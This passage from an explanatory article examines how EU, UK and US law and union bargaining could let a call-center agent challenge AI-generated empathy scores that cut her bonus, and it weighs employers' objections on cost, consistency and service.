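An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk workplace systems to December 2, 2027. Until then, the agent can't count on the new right to an explanation, because that right depends on the high-risk classification. Her employer could use the extra year to find out whether its managers understand the software well enough to overrule it, since many managers in the British call centers apparently didn't.

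Aloisi and De Stefano note that the Act doesn't cover management software outside its definition of AI. An example might be a program that simply deducts a point for every minute over ten, though it could put as much pressure on the agent as a language model could.

### A stronger law for platform workers

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives them rights that ordinary employees lack. It prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban applies whether or not the data is biometric or the system uses AI. If the agent took calls through a platform, software that inferred her mood from a transcript would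 be illegal, but the same software might be legal if she were an employee.

If an empathy score rated only what she said, people could still argue about whether it contains data about her emotional state. But the directive would also help her challenge the score. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. A platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. If the decision violated her rights, the platform has to correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. She can also ask for an explanation from a person with the authority to change the decision.

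Governments had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having complied. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four had complied by December 3. The fourth seems to be Lithuania, judging by *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). In the other countries, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to wait for her government to write it into law.

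Governments may extend the directive's protections to other workers, but Germany doesn't plan to. According to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the government had not published a draft by late September, and the upper house of parliament had asked it to present a bill.

The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could narrow the gap between platform workers and other employees. It would include a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, independent human review, and the suspension of harmful systems. They also want it to hold employers responsible for software bought from vendors, so that employers couldn't send workers to a help desk in another country.

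Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reports that the Commission is expected to publish the proposal on December 15 and that trade unions have already asked it to rework the text. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a final version, so the proposal is unlikely to help the agent with this year's bonus.

### Britain considers a duty to negotiate

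Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. If the agent worked there, she could use the UK GDPR to see her data and contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Having a manager approve every score without looking at it wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. Her employer should have assessed the risks to workers' data before it began scoring every call.

The UK government asked whether workers need more than this in *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from July 8 to September 30. The document proposes eight principles for technology that monitors workers, including a clear purpose, worker engagement, human oversight and regular accuracy checks. Another is that employers should use the least intrusive data that serves their purpose. An employer that only wanted to understand general patterns could then use team figures, as Burger King says it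 does with Patty.

The government set out three options and said it had no settled preference. It could also decide to do nothing.

- *A statutory code of practice.* Workers couldn't sue just because an employer ignored the code. But if a worker won a related claim, such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could raise her compensation by up to 25 percent. An award of £8,000 could become £10,000.
- *A legal duty to consult and negotiate.* Employers would have to talk to unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring technology, with the aim of reaching agreement. They could still go ahead without one.
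- *Guidance.* The government could update it easily, and employers could ignore it.

The code would do little for an agent who has lost part of a bonus but not her job, because she may have no claim in which a tribunal could increase the award. A duty to negotiate could help her much more, but only if it covered changes to existing systems as well as new ones. The government acknowledges that companies often introduce monitoring through pilots, updates and gradual expansion. If the vendor's update lowered her score, her employer might say it had introduced nothing new.

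The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, reminded the government of Labour's earlier promise that proposals for surveillance technology would "at a minimum" be subject to consultation and negotiation, and that existing collective agreements on surveillance would stand. The TUC's response to the consultation, *Make Work Pay*, argues that employers introduce these systems without the negotiation needed to adopt them fairly and effectively. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70 percent had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. Union members who answer such surveys may be more critical than other workers, and the survey predates today's AI. But Pannini and Benassi also found that British call centers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt AI.

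If an employer consults worker representatives only after signing the contract, the representatives are mostly limited to asking for better explanations and appeals, because the employer has usually already accepted the vendor's definition of empathy.

### American rights depend on the state

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, or SB 7. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on one to discipline or dismiss someone. Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would require notices even for harmless tools. He also wanted to see first how the state's new privacy regulations worked. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026.

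Those privacy regulations could help the agent if her employer is large enough to fall under California's privacy law. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about workers, including bonuses, must give notice and explain on request how the technology reached its result. But the rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not cover a decision by a manager who understands the score, considers other evidence and has the authority to change the result.

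Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about discipline, promotion and similar matters, and it prohibits uses that discriminate. An agent might have a claim under that ban if she could show that the software marks down her accent, but she would not if she could show only that it marks down everybody.

American biometric laws offer less protection against emotion recognition than the European ban. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, for example, requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, which identifies a speaker. The act may not cover software that rates an agent's tone without identifying her from her voice. A 2025 California bill, AB 1221, proposed to ban emotion recognition in workplace surveillance tools.

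### Cost, consistency and service

Employers have reasonable objections to giving workers more control. Reviews take time, and a company with twelve agents may not have anyone who can spend weeks discussing a software update. Compulsory negotiation could also delay useful technology, and the UK government accepts that it could be especially hard on small firms without human resources departments.

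Reviewing challenged scores need not be expensive. Suppose a call center has 200 agents who each take 200 calls a month and challenge two scores. If every review takes 15 minutes, the company needs 100 hours a month, or about two-thirds of a full-time employee's hours, to review 1 percent of its 40,000 calls. That is a small expense for a company that saves a minute on most calls. If agents challenged ten scores each, the company would need three or four reviewers, but that many challenges would probably mean the scoring software was unsuitable.

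Human review can also make scores less consistent. If managers restore points to anyone who complains, confident workers will do better than shy ones, and two agents who said the same thing may get different bonuses. Employers bought the software partly to avoid such inconsistency. They can reduce it by treating a successful challenge as evidence that other scores may be wrong too. If an agent proves that the software made errors because of her accent, the company should check the scores of other people with that accent, including those who never complained.

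The objection about service is stronger in regulated work. A firm that advises bereaved clients must make sure its staff explain fees correctly, and it can't let them choose which calls it checks. An agent who refuses all scoring may leave her callers with worse service. But the employer can require a correct explanation of fees without basing bonuses on how sympathetic agents sound. The case for letting one side define the score alone gets weaker as the score depends more on judgment.

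Employers also worry that workers will game any rule they can see, but they can guard against that and still tell the agent why she lost €80.

### What unions can negotiate

Collective bargaining can address what the employer should reward, a question most of these laws don't cover. German law gives elected works councils a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could insist that empathy scores go only to trainers, or that they never affect pay. The AI Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than it does.

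American unions have negotiated similar limits on other kinds of monitoring. The Teamsters' contract with UPS generally prevents the company from firing a driver solely because of GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. A comparable clause in a call center would let a manager listen to an agent's calls because of a low score, but not fire her for the score alone. It wouldn't necessarily protect her bonus, and for that the union would also have to bargain over pay.

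Unions can also obtain information that a single worker can't. An American employer generally has to give a union the information it needs to handle a grievance, which might include scores for a whole team. If the agent saw only her own score fall by 15 points, she might conclude that she had become worse at her job. If her representative could see that everyone's score fell by that much in the same week, he would have good reason to suspect the vendor's update.

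The evidence that bargaining works is encouraging but limited. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2023), Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady found that worker representatives at call centers in Germany and Norway had won limits on how employers monitored individuals. Both countries have unusually strong worker representation, so bargaining may achieve less elsewhere. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but the result is evidence against the claim that employers must give up the benefits of AI if they consult workers.

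Unions without such rights depend on persuasion or pressure. Kaiser stopped testing an empathy tool after nurses organized a petition, though managers may have had other reasons. In Britain, Aegis the Union, the finance union behind *AI Starts with Workers*, is asking employers to sign a charter and campaigning for a law that would make them engage with recognized unions before introducing new technology.

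An agreement can also go out of date quickly. If it names a product and the vendor adds tone analysis a year later, the employer may argue that the agreement covers the new feature. Representatives could ask for notice of every change to the model, a trial period in which the new scores don't affect pay, and the right to go back to the old version. With those terms, the agent would have learned about the update before it affected her bonus, and the company could have compared a month of scores from both versions.
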